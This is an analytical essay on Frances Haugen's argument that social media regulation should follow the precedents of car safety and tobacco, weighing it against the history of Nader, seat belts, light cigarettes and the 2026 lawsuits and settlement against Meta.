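# Frances Haugen's comparison of tech regulation with car safety and tobacco

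## What Haugen compares, and what the comparison is meant to prove

Frances Haugen is an American data engineer who worked as a product manager at Facebook from 2019 to 2021 and then disclosed thousands of pages of its internal documents. She now campaigns for social media regulation and often compares that effort with earlier fights over car safety and tobacco. She uses the comparison to argue for transparency-first regulation, in which governments first give outsiders access to the platforms' data and then write detailed safety rules based on what they find.

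Haugen specializes in ranking, the software that decides what a user sees and in what order. In her written *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) to the US Senate, she says she has done this work since 2006, including at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. She joined Facebook after a close friend took up conspiracy theories online, although she said in WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023) that 4chan and Reddit probably had more to do with it than Facebook. Her first job there was to find ways to limit political misinformation where the company could not rely on outside fact-checkers, which meant most countries. She later worked on counter-espionage, and neither job dealt directly with children.

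Before Haugen left Facebook in May 2021, she photographed documents one by one and gave them to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, as Cadwalladr (2026) recounts in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*. That September the newspaper began to publish the Facebook Files, a series of nine articles according to Jahn's *Meta will complain for as long as it can* (2026). Among other things, the series showed that researchers at Instagram, which Facebook owned, knew the app was worsening some teenagers' body image and mental health while the company played this down in public. Haugen revealed her identity on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. Later that month the company renamed itself Meta.

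### Ranking and liability

Haugen often refers to engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely users are to react to them. She told WBUR that when a user opens the app, the system considers 100,000 or more items, estimates how likely the user is to click on, comment on or share each one, and puts the likeliest at the top. Until 2018, she said, Facebook had judged content by how long it kept people on the site. She argues that the newer method gives the most extreme posts the widest distribution because they provoke the most reactions. Neil Potts, then a Facebook vice president for trust and safety policy, rejected this in Michigan Public's *Whistleblower tells Congress that Facebook products harm kids and democracy* (2021). He said the company designs its products to increase "meaningful social interactions" and categorically denied that it profits from inflammatory material.

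Each user gets a different feed, so an outsider cannot simply obtain a copy of "the product" and test it.

The other part is Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Someone harmed by a post can usually sue its author but not the platform. It is less clear whether the law also protects a platform's decision to push the post to millions of people, and Haugen wants Congress to specify that it does not.

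### The passage and its two versions

Haugen makes the comparison in three sentences of her opening statement. According to Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Opening Statement Transcript* (2021), she told the senators that government took action when "we realized big tobacco was hiding the harms it caused", when "we figured out cars were safer with seat belts", and when it "learned that opioids were taking lives". She then implored them to do the same with Facebook.

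The written statement, dated 4 October, has a different third case: the government "is taking action against companies that hid evidence on opioids". Two of its three precedents therefore concern concealment, compared with only one in the spoken version. In both versions, the seat-belt sentence involves no concealment, since people discover a remedy and the government acts on it. The three cases are less alike than their shared refrain suggests, and tobacco supports an argument about secrecy much more directly than seat belts do.

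The written and spoken statements also differ on the proposal itself. Only the written statement calls data access the "foundation" on which Congress can build rules about consumer harm, illegal content, competition and algorithms. At the hearing, Haugen asked for "full transparency" without saying that it should come before those rules. Both versions liken Facebook's regulators to a transport department that can only watch cars drive down the highway. In the written one, she also imagines officials who have never crash-tested a car. In the spoken one, she adds a comparison with Google, whose search results any researcher can download and study. The text on Haugen's own website, *Opening Statement to Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation* (2021), matches what she said with one small exception. In the website text, Facebook tricks senators into thinking that privacy protections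 or changes to Section 230 will be sufficient. At the hearing she said such changes "alone", which more clearly allows that they could help.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the two versions give an argument of four steps.

1. Facebook knows from its own research that its products do harm, and its leaders keep that knowledge from the public.
2. Outsiders cannot check what the company says, because only Facebook can see how it builds each person's feed.
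3. In earlier industries, government acted once the facts were known.
4. The law should therefore open Facebook's data to researchers whom the company does not direct, and rules should follow from what they learn.

The leaked research is the evidence for the first step. Michigan Public reports that 13.5% of teenage girls said Instagram worsened suicidal thoughts and 17% said it contributed to their eating disorders. These self-reports record what girls believed the app was doing to them, which is serious information for a company to hold back, but they do not measure how much of the harm the app caused.

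The move from Haugen's third step to her fourth relies on a distinction between knowing that a product does harm and knowing which part of it to change. Near the end of her testimony, she declared that "we now know the truth about Facebook's destructive impact". If governments act once they know the truth, Congress could then have gone straight to writing rules. In her written statement, however, she says regulators can see some of the problems but not what causes them, and so "can't craft specific solutions". A leak can show that the product does harm, but knowing which part to change takes continuing access because the company keeps altering the product.

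Haugen does not always put transparency first. Politico's *Whistleblower to Senate* (2021) reports that later in the same hearing, senators asked her which legal change would have the biggest consequences for Facebook. She named a revision of Section 230 that would make companies answerable for their algorithms, over which she said they have complete control. Congress could pass that liability rule without opening any data. The two positions are compatible if liability gives companies a reason to change and access to data shows what the change should be. But then access has to come first only for the detailed rules, which is a weaker claim than her opening statement suggests.

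### A likeness and a contrast

Haugen uses the precedents in two ways, which need to be tested separately. Sometimes she argues that government stepped in when tobacco and car companies sold dangerous products, and should step in again. At other times she argues that Facebook is different, because outsiders can't examine its news feed the way scientists could test filtered cigarettes and regulators could examine a car.

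An objection to one use can leave the other unaffected. That month, an interviewer told Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, that talking to him felt a little like interviewing the head of a tobacco company. *We need to admit reality, Facebook whistleblower says* (2021), from Senator Klobuchar's office, reports that Clegg called the comparison "profoundly false" and said a third of the world's population enjoys using the apps. Clegg was answering the interviewer, not Haugen, but his point applies to part of her case. If social media does people a good deal of good, then cigarettes, which governments try to get people to give up, are a poor guide to how to treat it. Cars are a better guide, since they too are useful and popular, and governments made them safer without discouraging driving. His objection does not affect the contrast at all, because a product can please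 billions of people and still be impossible for outsiders to test.

If researchers could learn enough about platforms from surveys, their own experiments and documents that come out in court, Haugen's contrast with cars and tobacco would lose much of its force, and so would the case for a new right of access. The similarity she draws would be stronger, because the public would have the kind of facts on which, by her account, earlier governments acted.

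The two uses of the comparison also limit each other. If rules for cars and cigarettes worked because outsiders could examine the products, their success is poor evidence that rules will work for a product outsiders can't examine. Haugen proposes to make that examination possible by law. Her proposal follows far more from the contrast with cars and cigarettes than from the likeness, which by itself supports doing something but gives little guidance on what to do.

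### Facebook's reply in 2021

Facebook responded within hours, mostly by questioning Haugen's authority to speak on the subject. During the hearing, company spokesperson Andy Stone posted that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had no direct knowledge of the topic from her job. Afterwards, Lena Pietsch, the company's director of policy communications, described her in a statement quoted in *Whistleblower to Senate* as a former product manager who had stayed less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. Pietsch added that Haugen had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject.

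Facebook's account of Haugen's job is largely right, and she had already conceded the main point. She told Senator Ted Cruz that she had not worked directly on issues concerning children and that the documents were freely available inside the company. That admission weakens anything she said about why executives made particular decisions on Instagram, since she was not present when they made them. It does little to weaken the documents, which Facebook's own staff wrote. Facebook also complained that press coverage had mischaracterised the research. That complaint concerns what the research shows, and outsiders could settle it only by seeing more of the research, which is what Haugen was asking for.

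In a post after the hearing, part of which WBUR broadcast, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would create an industry-leading research programme in the first place. The question partly answers a charge of indifference, but Haugen's charge was that the company studied the harms, kept the findings to itself and chose profit, which a large research programme doesn't rule out. By 2023 she could add that Meta had since dismissed many of those researchers. Another insider supported her in August 2026, when Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified for a group of states suing the company. In Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he says that the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver features that addressed safety and wellbeing.

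Facebook agreed with Haugen on one point. Pietsch said it was time for Congress to create standard rules for the internet, which supports the last part of Haugen's argument but does not address the first.

### From the Senate to the cinema

Haugen's memoir *The Power of One* (2023) sharpened her charge of concealment. Quartz's *Frances Haugen knew it was time to blow the whistle at Facebook* quotes a passage in which she likens the company to cigarette makers, saying it knew "the toxic truth of its poison" and went on serving it to the public. For the book she also studied consumer advocate Ralph Nader's campaign against the car industry. In interviews that summer, she told the tobacco story differently. She had said in 2021 that "the government took action", but in July 2023 she told WBUR that action on tobacco never came at the federal level and that state attorneys general had brought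 it about, with a lawsuit that worked like a national law. She thought social media's "big tobacco moment" was just beginning.

By 2026 Haugen was applying the comparison to lawsuits against social media companies. During a Los Angeles trial over harm to a young user, she conceded in Democracy Now!'s *Social Media Addiction* (2026) that smokers who quit go through intense physical withdrawal, whereas medicine does not class dependence on social media as addiction. The scientific term is compulsive use. She still thought that Meta was using the distinction to play down the damage. After the jury found against Meta and Google in March, she likened a coming suit by many states to the tobacco litigation. She also began using the car as a standard of legal responsibility. In KVCR's *A Facebook whistleblower sees real change coming for social media accountability* (2026), she said the judge had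 let the case proceed because a company is responsible for how it designs a digital product, "just like if you were building a car". The claim avoids Section 230 because it concerns the product's design rather than the content of posts.

In the June El País interview *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents* (Pascual, 2026), Haugen said that Congress moves when large lawsuits look likely to succeed, and that serious discussion of tobacco laws began only after 46 states had won. This reverses the sequence of 2021, in which facts led to government action. Lawsuits now come first, but they also bring out facts, and she expected many more documents to emerge as evidence that summer. Disclosure through lawsuits needs no new right of access for researchers, though it yields only what the parties to a case ask for. By her account, her own leak led Meta to hire more safety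 staff for about two years. Then Elon Musk dismissed Twitter's safety team without suffering for it, and other companies followed. If she is right, publicity changed Meta's behaviour only for as long as neglecting safety seemed likely to hurt the company.

Haugen had become more optimistic by late August, when Meta settled with US attorneys general. She called the deal a great starting point for American regulation, as Hughes (2026) reports in *After Meta's US settlement, whistleblower more optimistic about child safety*. In October, Aaron Sorkin's film *The Social Reckoning*, whose main character is Haugen, led to another round of interviews. She had also begun to support whistleblowers at AI companies, according to Hinchliffe (2026) in *'The Social Reckoning' is Frances Haugen’s story, not Mark Zuckerberg’s*. But in Reason's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers*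 (2026), she was still asking for more transparency about how platforms rank and recommend content, as she had asked of the Senate.

Haugen's contrast between Facebook and physical products has stayed much the same for five years, but she has changed where she lays the blame. In 2021 she said Facebook hid "behind walls". In October 2026 she told Connor, in *Facebook whistleblower* (2026), that Zuckerberg is not evil and that there is nothing intrinsically special about Facebook. She said society spent 150 years working out how to govern physical technologies. It tests cars for safety, and any environmentalist can scrape the paint off a mug and find lead in it. Meta, she said, was the first company to bring an "intangible, personalised product" to such a scale. On her earlier account, a law forcing the company to open its files would solve most of the problem, but on the later one somebody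 would also have to work out how to test a personalised feed for safety.

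## Cars: Ralph Nader, seat belts and testing by outsiders

In her written Senate statement of 2021, Haugen adds that a transport department that could only watch cars on the highway would not "even know that seat belts could exist". Its officials would see the wrecks without learning what had killed the people inside, and they could hardly think of a remedy if they had never examined a car.

By 2023 she was also asking why Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in late 1965, had led within a year to congressional inquiries, new laws and a Department of Transportation. She put this question to Sullivan in *The Frances Haugen interview*, and said Americans were still having "very, very basic conversations" about transparency for platforms.

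Haugen answered that there were easily 100,000 automotive engineers in the world in Nader's time who could confirm that seat belts would save lives. In *Frances Haugen* (2023), an episode of the journalist Katie Couric's podcast Next Question, she guessed that only 300 or 400 people really understood systems like Facebook's when she came forward. She thought many of them were too narrowly trained to see the social consequences of their work. She also told Sullivan that no university taught the trade-offs in designing a social network, and she blamed the companies for this.

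### The ecosystem of accountability

Engineers who know about a danger still need someone to press the company. Haugen calls the groups that did this for cars the "ecosystem of accountability", and most of them had a financial reason to find out how cars fail. By her account, insurers paid for public research because an insurer may avoid paying for a crash if the car, rather than the driver, was at fault. That money supported laboratories at places like the University of Michigan, which trained graduate students whom carmakers could later hire. Injury lawyers looked for defects, found the people who had been hurt, and sued.

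All of these groups need access to the product. Anyone can buy a car and crash it, or take apart a new iPhone on the day it goes on sale, so Haugen thinks Apple has little reason to lie. Only a platform company can see its data, which leaves insurers and lawyers with little information. Haugen is trying to build the missing groups herself. According to New York Journal of Books' *The Power of One*, her nonprofit Beyond the Screen plans to train lawyers for class actions, guide pension funds on selling their shares, and build simulated platforms that people can experiment on.

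Haugen told Connor in October 2026 that Meta's product is intangible and personalised. Both qualities make it harder to inspect, but personalisation is the more serious obstacle. Plenty of software is intangible, and people test it by buying a copy. A crash test works because one car represents every car of that model. No single feed represents all the others, so a researcher would need either a great many feeds or access to the system that builds them.

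### What happened in 1965 and 1966

Congress passed laws within a year of Nader's book, but Senator Abraham Ribicoff had opened hearings on car safety on 22 March 1965, eight months before it was published. The journalist Kenneth Whyte gives this date in his Quillette essay *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’*, which draws on his book *The Sack of Detroit* (2021). Whyte is hostile to Nader's campaign, but his chronology is detailed. Nader was already an unpaid adviser to Ribicoff's subcommittee, and when General Motors executives testified, he sat behind a door and passed notes to the senator's aide. Senator Robert Kennedy got the executives to admit that the company had spent about $1.25 million on outside safety research in a year when it made $1.7 billion in profit.

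General Motors then hired detectives to investigate Nader. They told his acquaintances that they were vetting him for a prospective employer and asked about his private life. Daugherty recounts for History.com that the company admitted the investigation but called it "routine". Its executives had to apologise to Ribicoff's panel. Later in 1966, President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act and the Highway Safety Act (Lecker, 2021, *Nader Launches the Consumer Rights Movement*).

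The US government proposed the first federal car-safety standards in December 1966, issued them in February 1967 and put them into force on 1 January 1968. These dates come from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety agency.

Haugen told Couric that cars had no seat belts in 1965, which is wrong for new cars. Ford and Chrysler had offered lap belts as an option on some 1956 models. Wisconsin required them in the front seats of new cars in 1961, about half the states had some kind of belt law by 1964, and American manufacturers made front lap belts standard by 1964 or 1965. Haugen is right that there were no airbags, and her parents' stories of children tumbling around the back of a station wagon are plausible, since belts were not required at every seat until the first federal standards.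 But the front belts came from state laws, which carmakers had resisted. Lecker notes that carmakers' lobbyists defeated a New York seat-belt bill in 1960.

By saying "within a year" in her question, Haugen therefore leaves out about a decade of work by doctors, state legislatures and federal purchasing officials. The slow pace of platform law in the five years since the Facebook Files looks less unusual when compared with that decade.

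The speed may also have a different explanation from hers. Whyte quotes *Fortune*'s reporter at the time, who found that many supporters of the bill considered General Motors' conduct "the most important single factor" in getting a tough law through Congress. If they were right, the company's blunder mattered more than the number of engineers who could vouch for Nader. Car standards also raised none of the free-speech objections that platform laws face.

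### Who could confirm Nader's case

Haugen cites no source for the figure of 100,000 engineers, which may be a round guess. The number matters less than whether those engineers spoke up. Haugen says they had known about seat belts for years and were afraid to act, so their number alone can't explain why the public believed Nader.

In Whyte's history, doctors made the first serious case against the design of car interiors. In the mid-1950s they began to view a crash as two collisions: the car hits something, then the people inside hit the dashboard, the steering wheel or the road. Their patients' injuries showed them which parts to change, and they asked for padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns and stronger door latches. They needed no data from the manufacturers because they could compare an injury with the part of the car that had caused it, but a doctor who treats a teenager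 for an eating disorder cannot see what Instagram showed her. On this point, the history supports Haugen's argument better than her example of the engineers does.

The ecosystem of accountability was also less developed in 1965 than she suggests. Lawyers had filed more than 100 suits over the Chevrolet Corvair, the rear-engined General Motors car that Nader attacked in his book, and Cornell University was collecting data on crash injuries. But The Common Reader's *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore* repeats Nader's figures of about $166 in research spending for each road death and $53,000 in safety spending for each aviation death. Nader had also accused universities of ignoring the subject, and according to Whyte he listed insurance agents among the people who made a living from crashes. Some of what Haugen admires came after the law, including the national file of fatal crashes, which begins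 in 1975.

When a product is open to testing, outsiders can clear a company as well as accuse it, another advantage that Haugen doesn't mention. Under pressure from Nader, NHTSA tested the Corvair and found that it handled at least as well as some other cars of its time. The finding came too late to save the model, but a platform with a good case could use similar independent tests to prove it.

Outsiders can miss faults even when they can test a car themselves. Steinzor (2015) recalls General Motors ignition switches that could cut out when a driver's knee brushed the key chain, which disabled the airbags, and Takata airbags that could fire shrapnel into people's faces. Someone could have bought one of these cars and crashed it without triggering either fault. Finding such faults takes records from many cars or from the manufacturer, and Haugen wants similar records from platforms. General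 Motors' safety spending was also hard for outsiders to check. The company later put the total at $193 million a year, including testing, engineering and driver training, but only its own accountants could say what belonged in that figure.

### What the rules achieved

American driving has become far safer since the 1960s. Kahane counts 28,183 deaths among people in cars and light trucks in 1960, when Americans drove 662 billion miles, and 21,696 in 2012, when they drove 2,653 billion. The death rate fell 81%, from about 4.3 to 0.8 per 100 million miles. The rate for all road deaths, including pedestrians and motorcyclists, was an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter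 of 2026.

Safer vehicles account for roughly half of the fall in the risk of death up to 2012. Kahane estimates that safety equipment cut the risk by 56%, while everything else, including better roads, medicine and changes in who was driving, cut it by 57%. Together they left about 19% of the original risk. Kahane also estimates that vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. That total includes lives saved by equipment that carmakers installed before any federal standard required it, and by some that no standard ever required, so it overstates what the 1966 law achieved. *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021), published by the Center for Study of Responsive Law, one of Nader's organisations, claims that 4.2 million lives have been saved since 1966. Whyte objects that an earlier claim of 3.5 million included the effects of drunk-driving laws and compulsory belt use.

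Seat belts could do little until people wore them. Kahane examined 34,889 older cars in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1985, each with a driver and a front passenger, and in 97% of the cars neither person wore a belt. People who die in crashes are less likely than most to have buckled up, so belt use on the road was higher than these figures suggest. Then the states began to require drivers to wear belts. Between 1984 and 1988 millions of people started using belts that had been in their cars for years, and Kahane's measure of vehicle risk improved suddenly for the only time in half a century. Belt use rose from less than 60% in 1984 to 86% in 2012. Nader had opposed such laws. He told a government hearing in 1983 that they would fail, citing Prohibition as evidence.

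In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people who feel protected drive less carefully, and that the extra crashes and pedestrian deaths had cancelled out the benefit of the new standards. Kahane's count of lives saved can't be used to test this argument, because it doesn't consider whether safety features caused some of the crashes. If wearing a seat belt makes a driver reckless and the belt then saves the driver in the resulting crash, that counts as a life saved.

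Other evidence counts against Peltzman's argument. Kahane's index of vehicle risk had fallen by less than 10% by 1975 because so many older cars were still on the road, so Peltzman was looking for a benefit that had barely begun to appear. Vehicle risk halved between 1983 and 2012. Careless driving could have cancelled that gain only if the risk from everything else had doubled, but that risk fell slightly. Better emergency care and less drunk driving could still have hidden a smaller rise in risk from careless driving. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested for such an effect in 2003 by comparing states before and after seat belt laws. They found that belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, though by less than the government had assumed, and they found no significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

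### Inspection, standards and ratings

The 1966 safety act let officials set binding standards. The government began publishing crash ratings for car buyers only in 1979, eleven years after the first standards took effect. Third Bit's May 2026 blog post *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, which compares cars with tech in general and does not mention Haugen, argues that buyers look mostly at price, fuel economy and styling and seldom seek out the ratings. According to Kahane, though, voluntary changes connected with the rating programme saved the lives of people who wore belts. Even so, the history of car safety supports inspection by regulators much more clearly than it supports disclosure to consumers.

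Haugen could reply, in line with her written statement, that regulators have to inspect a product before they can set standards for it. The details of car regulation support this. For example, one of the first federal standards requires the lock on a folding seat back to withstand a forward force of 20 times the seat back's weight. Regulators could not write or enforce that rule by watching cars on the road.

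However, events did not follow the order as strictly as her argument needs. Regulators based much of their early rulemaking on standards that the industry's engineers had already written, and learned later which rules worked. They required seat-back locks from 1968, but in 1987 NHTSA could detect no overall reduction in deaths or injuries from them. The requirement for stronger door locks worked better, and Kahane thinks it was saving about 400 lives a year by 1982. In both cases officials made a rule on incomplete evidence and collected better evidence afterwards. Congress could do the same with platforms if it secured the data needed to check the results.

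Much of that later evidence came from watching the highway, through public crash records. To measure the effect of lap belts, Kahane compared drivers with the passengers beside them. Where neither wore a belt, about 92 drivers died for every 100 passengers who died. Where only the driver wore one, about 65 did. Both people were in the same crash, so its severity cancels out, and the difference implies that the belt cut the driver's risk by about 30%. Haugen told Sullivan that only the platforms can really do causal studies of social media, but researchers got this causal estimate without help from manufacturers because police recorded who had died and who had worn a belt. No public record links a teenager's illness to what Instagram showed her, so Haugen's imaginary transport department, which watches cars on the highway, would know more than Facebook's regulators do.

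### Cars as an argument against the reformers

Whyte uses the same history to warn against rushing to regulate tech. He points out that road deaths per mile fell by 80% between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, before any federal car-safety law. He also argues that the most useful devices were already coming into use by 1966, after the government required safety equipment in the cars it bought and carmakers made most of the same changes to the cars they sold to everyone else. He thinks Congress wanted to punish General Motors and excuse bad drivers, and that politicians are now blaming tech companies in the same way for problems that are partly the fault of governments and users.

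Some of Whyte's argument holds up well. Researchers found that a door came open in 43% of the crashes they recorded involving cars built before 1956. For 1964 to 1966 models, the figure had fallen to 17% before the first federal standard took effect. Whyte is less convincing when he credits the states with seat belts. The states secured lap belts, which can let the head and chest snap forward in a frontal crash, while federal rules later required the combined lap and shoulder belt that cars have now. He also concedes that airbags, which NHTSA championed, saved 76,114 lives by 2012. Most of the measures he would have preferred are also regulation, including laws on belt use and drunk driving, and he describes buyers' reluctance to pay for safety as a market failure.

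Indie Auto's *Whyte's The Sack of Detroit gives auto history a hard-core libertarian spin* (2021), following the journalist Nicholas Lemann, argues that Nader's movement cared about how companies treated consumers but not enough about how large those companies became, which helped Amazon, Facebook and Google to grow with little trouble from antitrust law. Opening Facebook's data would not by itself limit its size.

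Whyte published his essay in mid-September 2021, before Haugen had revealed her identity, so he was not answering her. His history also has no bearing on her claim that outsiders could examine cars but can't examine feeds.

The same month, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, used cars to defend social media. The podcast host Peter Kafka had asked him whether apps that research shows to be harmful should be restricted, as cigarettes are. Mosseri rejected the comparison and said that more people die because of cars, but "cars create way more value in the world than they destroy", according to Mediaite's *Instagram Head Stands By ‘Less than Perfect’ Metaphor Defending App*. Zachary Loeb, a doctoral candidate quoted in Penn Today (2021), thought Facebook had stopped presenting itself as a revolutionary technology and now wanted to be seen as an ordinary one that people put up with.

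Critics replied that governments license drivers, crash-test cars and set speed limits. In PetaPixel's *Instagram’s Chief Compares Social Media Dangers to Car Accidents* (2021), the reporter Deepa Seetharaman, who used to cover the car industry, adds that carmakers had to be "shoved" into accepting seat belts they knew would save lives. Others objected that cars do harm beyond crashes, since they have also reshaped cities and polluted the air. Mosseri was responding to press reports based on Haugen's documents. She made her own comparison to the Senate about three weeks later, so neither he nor these critics were answering it. Mosseri admitted that his metaphor was "less than perfect" and complained that people had ignored the next part of the interview, in which Kafka asked whether social media needed as much regulation as cars and Mosseri said that regulation was needed but could "cause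 more problems".

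## Tobacco: hidden research, lawsuits and slow legislation

In her written Senate statement, Haugen contrasts Facebook with filtered cigarettes. She recounts that manufacturers claimed filters made smoking safer, and that independent scientists proved filtered cigarettes were a greater threat to health. The tobacco companies hid what they knew, but anyone could buy a packet and test the smoke.

### Filters and "light" cigarettes

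For decades, machine tests of cigarette smoke misled people about how much tar and nicotine smokers inhaled. American manufacturers promoted filters heavily in the 1950s, after the first large studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and by 1960 about half the cigarettes sold in the United States had filters. "Light" and "low-tar" brands followed, many with tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission measured tar and nicotine with a machine that took identical puffs at fixed intervals. The machine left the holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers and drew harder until they got the nicotine they were used to.

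Independent researchers at first thought the new low-tar cigarettes were less harmful. Some early studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked them, and in 1981 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, advised smokers who could not quit to switch to them. In 1983 Neal Benowitz and colleagues measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' blood and found that people who smoked low-nicotine brands took in about as much nicotine as other smokers. The National Cancer Institute did not conclude until 2001 that decades of design changes had brought no important fall in disease. The word "light" stayed on American packets until 2010.

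The safety claim therefore persisted for about half a century while the product was openly sold. Haugen's phrase "greater threat" is also too strong. The Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that changes in cigarette design had raised the risk of one type of lung cancer, but found only suggestive evidence that ventilated filters contributed to the increase.

Still, the full history of tobacco supports her proposal better than her short version does. Outside scientists had the cigarettes but knew too little about how people smoked them, which the companies' own researchers were studying by the 1970s. The same problem is worse with a news feed, because its effects depend on what each user sees and does, and the platform keeps those records.

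### What Congress did, and when

The dates don't fit very well with Haugen's 2026 statement to El País that Congress seriously discussed anti-tobacco laws only after 46 states had won.

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who did not. Only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. Doll and Hill needed nothing from the tobacco companies, because patients could say how much they smoked and hospitals had their diagnoses. In 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and put the average male smoker's risk at nine to ten times a non-smoker's. Congress passed a labelling law the following year, long before anyone leaked the industry's secrets.

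That law helped the companies. It required packets to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", but stopped states and federal agencies from requiring any other health warning on them. Congress passed a tougher law in 1969, which banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. The labelling laws also helped the companies in court. In a case brought by Rose Cipollone, a smoker who died of lung cancer, the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the 1969 law blocked claims that later advertising should have carried stronger warnings, but that claims of fraud could go ahead. The companies could also point to the labels to argue that smokers knew the risk, and the jury in that case had held Cipollone 80% responsible.

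Surgeon General Vivek Murthy proposed a similar warning label for social media in 2024. If Congress copied the 1965 law closely, the new law could protect platforms from stronger state warnings while requiring only a short label that teenagers might ignore.

The industry's secrets mattered much more in the 1990s. *Big Tobacco wars hint at how long Congress could take* (Gordon, 2021) recounts how seven tobacco executives swore to a House committee in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, which their companies' internal documents contradicted. Mississippi sued the industry that year to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. Because the states had paid these costs themselves, the companies could less easily argue that smokers had chosen the risk.

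The suits ended in the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, under which the largest manufacturers have paid 46 states more than $200 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Because the states settled, it is not quite accurate to say they won. Congress had also been debating a major tobacco bill from Senator John McCain that would have raised cigarette prices and let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, but it failed in the Senate in June 1998, five months before the agreement. Congress did not give the agency that authority until 2009.

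Haugen is right that the lawsuits pushed Congress towards a broad law, but Congress took more than ten years to pass one after the states got their money. Phil Schiliro, who worked for the chairman of the 1994 hearing, told Gordon two days after Haugen testified that her disclosures would eventually lead to legislation, though not right away. He said public opinion had turned against tobacco in the 15 years after the hearing but had not yet turned against tech.

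### The verdicts of March 2026

Two state juries found against Meta on consecutive days. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and put children at risk. The state's case was about sexual predators rather than compulsive use. The penalty was $375 million, according to Claims Journal (2026). In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

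El País quotes Haugen as putting the New Mexico penalty at $325 million, which she scaled up to roughly $55 billion for the whole country. The same calculation with the correct figure gives about $60 billion.

The Los Angeles verdict of 25 March is closer to the tobacco cases. A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said addiction to Instagram and YouTube had worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for the harm and awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July.

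Haugen told Jahn that the verdicts were comparable to the litigation over asbestos, opioids and the weedkiller Roundup, and that damages could reach a trillion dollars. According to Mobile World Capital, a Barcelona technology foundation, she multiplied 150,000 affected children by $6 million each to get $900 billion. The calculation assumes that every child could prove what K.G.M. proved. Asbestos victims could often prove what had made them ill because asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that rarely has any other cause, but depression has many causes, so each plaintiff has to show that the platform contributed.

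No jury has decided the cases that came next. Meta settled a federal school-district case in May, three weeks before trial. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* that a Florida teenager dropped a suit in July, days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled and left Meta as the only defendant. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) expects the next federal school-district trial, in a case brought by Tucson Unified in Arizona, in January 2027. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts remain open.

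### The states' settlement

The largest case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August and ended eight days later. Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms and pay the same amount between them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, put Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so even the full payment would cost it less than 1% of that revenue each year.

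Meta must also change its apps for users under 18. Unless a parent lifts the limits, these users get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists a ban on showing like counts and an option for a non-personalised feed. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Meta's $18 billion settlement* (2026) that the algorithmic feed remains the default. Teenagers who don't switch it off will therefore still get engagement-based ranking, Haugen's main complaint since 2021.

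Commentators immediately compared the deal with the 1998 tobacco settlement, although the three cited here were not responding to Haugen. PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists the similarities: many states sued together and settled before a verdict, the company admitted no liability, and it will pay over a decade under independent monitoring. In an article on interest.co.nz, Shelley Marshall argues that Meta has copied the tobacco companies' strategy of paying and accepting some limits to keep selling the product. According to Game Industry Library, the analyst Eric Seufert doubts that Meta will lose many daily users because of the limits and rejects the idea of a "Big Tobacco moment".

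The Meta deal goes further than the tobacco deal in changing the product itself. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) notes that a cigarette today is nearly identical to one made in 1995, and that cigarette makers covered their payments by raising prices. Platforms that are free to use cannot do that.

The tobacco litigation did more for disclosure because it put millions of pages of company documents into public archives, where researchers still use them. According to California's announcement, an auditor will have wide access and can take concerns to the attorneys general, but the announcement doesn't mention a public archive. The settlement also came before Mark Zuckerberg had testified. Lawsuits can make company documents public, as Haugen hopes, but a defendant can end that process by paying to settle.

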